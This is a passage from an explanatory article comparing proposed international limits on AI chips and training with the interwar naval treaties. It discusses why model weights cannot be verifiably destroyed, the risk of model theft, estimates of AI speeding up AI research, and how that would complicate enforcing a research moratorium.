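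Finke proposes raising the cap in steps, so that the agreement rather than the stock of chips sets the pace. MIRI's plan to track new chips would control where they go but not how many there are. Both plans work only as long as the agreement lasts. If it ended on a single day, as the limits on fleet totals did in 1936, companies could use everything they had stored up. Barnett also warns that governments expecting a ban could build up secret stocks of chips before it takes effect.

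### Copies and successors

When a navy scuttled a battleship, its rivals could confirm that the ship was gone. A finished AI model is a set of files. Barnett's 2026 paper puts the size of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A government could delete all of them and still be unable to prove it to a rival, so an AI agreement cannot rely on scrapping as the Washington treaty did.

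Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run a copy. A spy who stole the plans of *Yamato* would still have needed a large dockyard and four years to build the ship, while someone who steals a model can start using it almost at once. For this reason MIRI wants a halt before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to look for clusters small enough to hide in an ordinary building.

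AI models also differ from battleships in that they already do some of the work of designing their successors. Epoch AI reports in its list that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI takes the rise as a sign of help from AI.

Tadepalli modelled what could happen if AI kept improving AI research while the number of chips and human researchers stayed the same. In the model, progress speeds up indefinitely only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency with which AI does those tasks. Tadepalli's central estimate from recent data comfortably meets the first condition. For the second, the central estimate is 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research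 effort, barely above the threshold of 1, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49 per cent of the simulations.

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Runaway growth occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which a moratorium would try to create. Ho expects such shortages to slow progress greatly and doubts that runaway progress would occur, but does not rule it out.

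AI systems that can do research would make a research ban harder to enforce, even if they never led to runaway progress. Inspectors can interview people and notice when well-known scientists disappear into a secret project, but they cannot do this with copies of a model running in a data centre. Scher would allow inference only while nobody has trained a dangerous model, and Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially speed up the development of one that could cause a catastrophe. By that standard, a government that waited until AI could do most AI research before halting training would also have to restrict the use of existing models.
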